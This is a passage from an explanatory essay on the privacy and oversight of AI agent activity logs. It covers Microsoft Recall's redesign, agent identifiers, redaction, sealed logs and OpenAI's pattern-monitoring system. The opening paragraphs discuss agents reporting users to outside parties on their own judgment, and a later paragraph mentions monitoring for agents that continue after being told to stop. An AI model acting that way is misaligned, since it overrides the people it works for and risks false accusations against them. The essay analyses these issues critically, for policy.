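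The argument for letting agents report wrongdoing is that they may see evidence no honest person sees. If managers are hiding deaths in a drug trial, an agent helping prepare the paperwork may be best placed to report it. Society protects human whistleblowers for the same reason. But a human employee usually knows the company, can ask a colleague for an explanation and takes a personal risk by speaking out, which discourages careless accusations. An agent lacks these checks and may run in millions of places at once. If agents handled 100 million tasks a week and wrongly reported someone in one task out of a million, they would make 100 false accusations every week.

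Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes the values and behavior the company wants from the model. It accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to basically rule it out for now. The reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue. This seems right for a personal agent, because an agent that refuses avoids helping with a crime and doesn't send anyone's private messages to the police. An employer could also give workplace agents an internal channel for raising concerns, with a person deciding what to do about each one.

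### Microsoft's Recall and its redesign

Microsoft faced many of the same problems with Recall, a feature it announced in May 2024 to help people find anything they had seen on their Windows PC. Recall is not an agent, but its first design stored much the same kind of material as an agent log:

- It saved a picture of the screen every few seconds and used text recognition to make the words searchable.
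- It kept everything on the computer and sent nothing to Microsoft. On a PC with a small drive, the default storage space held about three months of pictures.
- It did not hide passwords or bank account numbers.
- Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers objected that local storage was not enough. Kevin Beaumont found that the database of recognized text was readable while the user was logged in, so malicious software could copy months of a user's recorded activity in seconds. Others worried about abusive partners who knew the password. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

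Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned Recall. It was now off by default, and users had to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face, fingerprint or PIN check, before they could search it. Recall encrypted the pictures, processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory and tried to filter out passwords, card numbers and identity numbers. Users could also remove Recall completely. On a work computer, an administrator could make Recall available but could not turn on recording for an employee. Microsoft released this version in April 2025.

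The redesign addressed most of the objections about theft, but it could not protect other people's privacy. If someone sends a message set to disappear after an hour, Recall may still have a screenshot of it on the recipient's computer. The messaging service Signal therefore changed its Windows app in May 2025 to block screenshots by default.

OpenAI appears to have learned from this. In August 2026 it added Computer History, which records what people do in chosen apps and websites, to the ChatGPT Mac app for business customers. The feature takes no screenshots, according to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*. An administrator has to enable it, and each employee then decides whether to join and can pause it or delete what it has stored. But employers still have more power than employees, and a manager could make it clear that refusing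 would look bad.

### Agent identifiers and activity records

Websites and other outsiders often cannot tell whose agent they are dealing with. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three remedies in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring of what they do, and logs of their activity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an identifier could build on the technology people already use to sign in to one website with an account from another. In outline, it would work like this:

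1. The user proves their identity to a sign-in service they trust.
2. The user gives the agent a digitally signed credential that says what it may do, such as book appointments but not spend more than $100.
3. The agent presents the credential to a website.
4. The website checks the signature and the limits, and records the identifier with whatever the agent does.

With such a system, the man who bought Robb's keyboard could have known he was bargaining with an agent. A website that noticed an intrusion could also contact the company behind the agent at once. This works only if the agent presents its credential, and an agent that breaks into a system may well not. Identifiers would therefore help most if important websites refused agents without one.

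Organizations could use an agent's identifier to track a person everywhere. If Ana's agent used the same one at the clinic, the pharmacy and her bank, they could combine their records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. One solution is for the agent to use a different identifier at every website. Only the sign-in service would be able to link them, and only after a documented incident.

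OpenAI already recommends a simpler identifier, though for users rather than agents. Its *Safety best practices* asks businesses that build products on its models to send a code for each user, so that OpenAI can tell which one is causing trouble. It suggests hashing the user's email address, which turns it into a code that does not contain the address. This is better than sending the address, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one the same way and look for a match. Two businesses that used the same method would also send the same code for the same person. Each business could prevent both problems by adding its own secret value to the address before hashing it.

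Lawmakers have also begun to require activity records. Under the EU's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, must be able to log events automatically, and the organizations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. An organization can keep them for much longer unless data protection law requires earlier deletion.

### Ways to limit what the log exposes

The simplest limit is to keep the log on a device the user controls, so that the AI company has less data to hand over or lose. But Recall shows that a local log also needs strong protection, and someone who uses an agent to commit fraud could delete the evidence.

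Redaction removes private details before the log is stored. Ana's log could record that the agent had searched her email, opened one letter, completed a form and paid a deposit, without the letter's text or the card number. A reviewer could use this log to check most of what the agent did, but not whether it had misread the letter. Automatic filters miss some private details, so redaction works best when the software never records them.

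A company could also keep different parts of the log for different periods, for example deleting screenshots after a week and keeping the list of actions for six months. Short retention can erase evidence before anyone discovers a problem. Australia learned of the June breach in September, when a 30-day log would already have expired unless OpenAI had saved it. A company should therefore preserve the relevant part of the log as soon as it suspects an incident, and let the rest expire.

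The strongest limit is a sealed log that nobody opens unless something goes wrong. Cockpit voice recorders have worked this way for decades. They continuously overwrite their oldest audio, investigators listen to the recording after an accident, and American law forbids the investigating agency from publishing it. For an agent, the company could encrypt the log and divide the key between the user and an independent body, so that neither could open it alone. The rules would also need a way to open the log, perhaps with a judge's approval, when a user refuses to cooperate after a serious incident.

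In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system with some of these features for business customers with zero data retention agreements. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that would look for dangerous patterns across many interactions, including an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop. The customer would store the content or hold the only keys to it. OpenAI's staff would see the type and severity of the risk but not the conversations, apart from images flagged as possible CSAM. The customer could investigate an alert and choose whether to send OpenAI more information.

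This is much less intrusive than having employees read the log, and it shows that a company can look for patterns over time without giving its staff an archive. It has two weaknesses. OpenAI's reviewers cannot correct a false alarm unless the customer shows them the content, and the software could still look for other things if OpenAI changed its categories. OpenAI could address the second weakness by publishing the list of categories and letting an outside auditor check that the software sends alerts for nothing else. OpenAI designed the system for organizations, but people like Ana, who connect an agent to their own inbox, would benefit at least as much.
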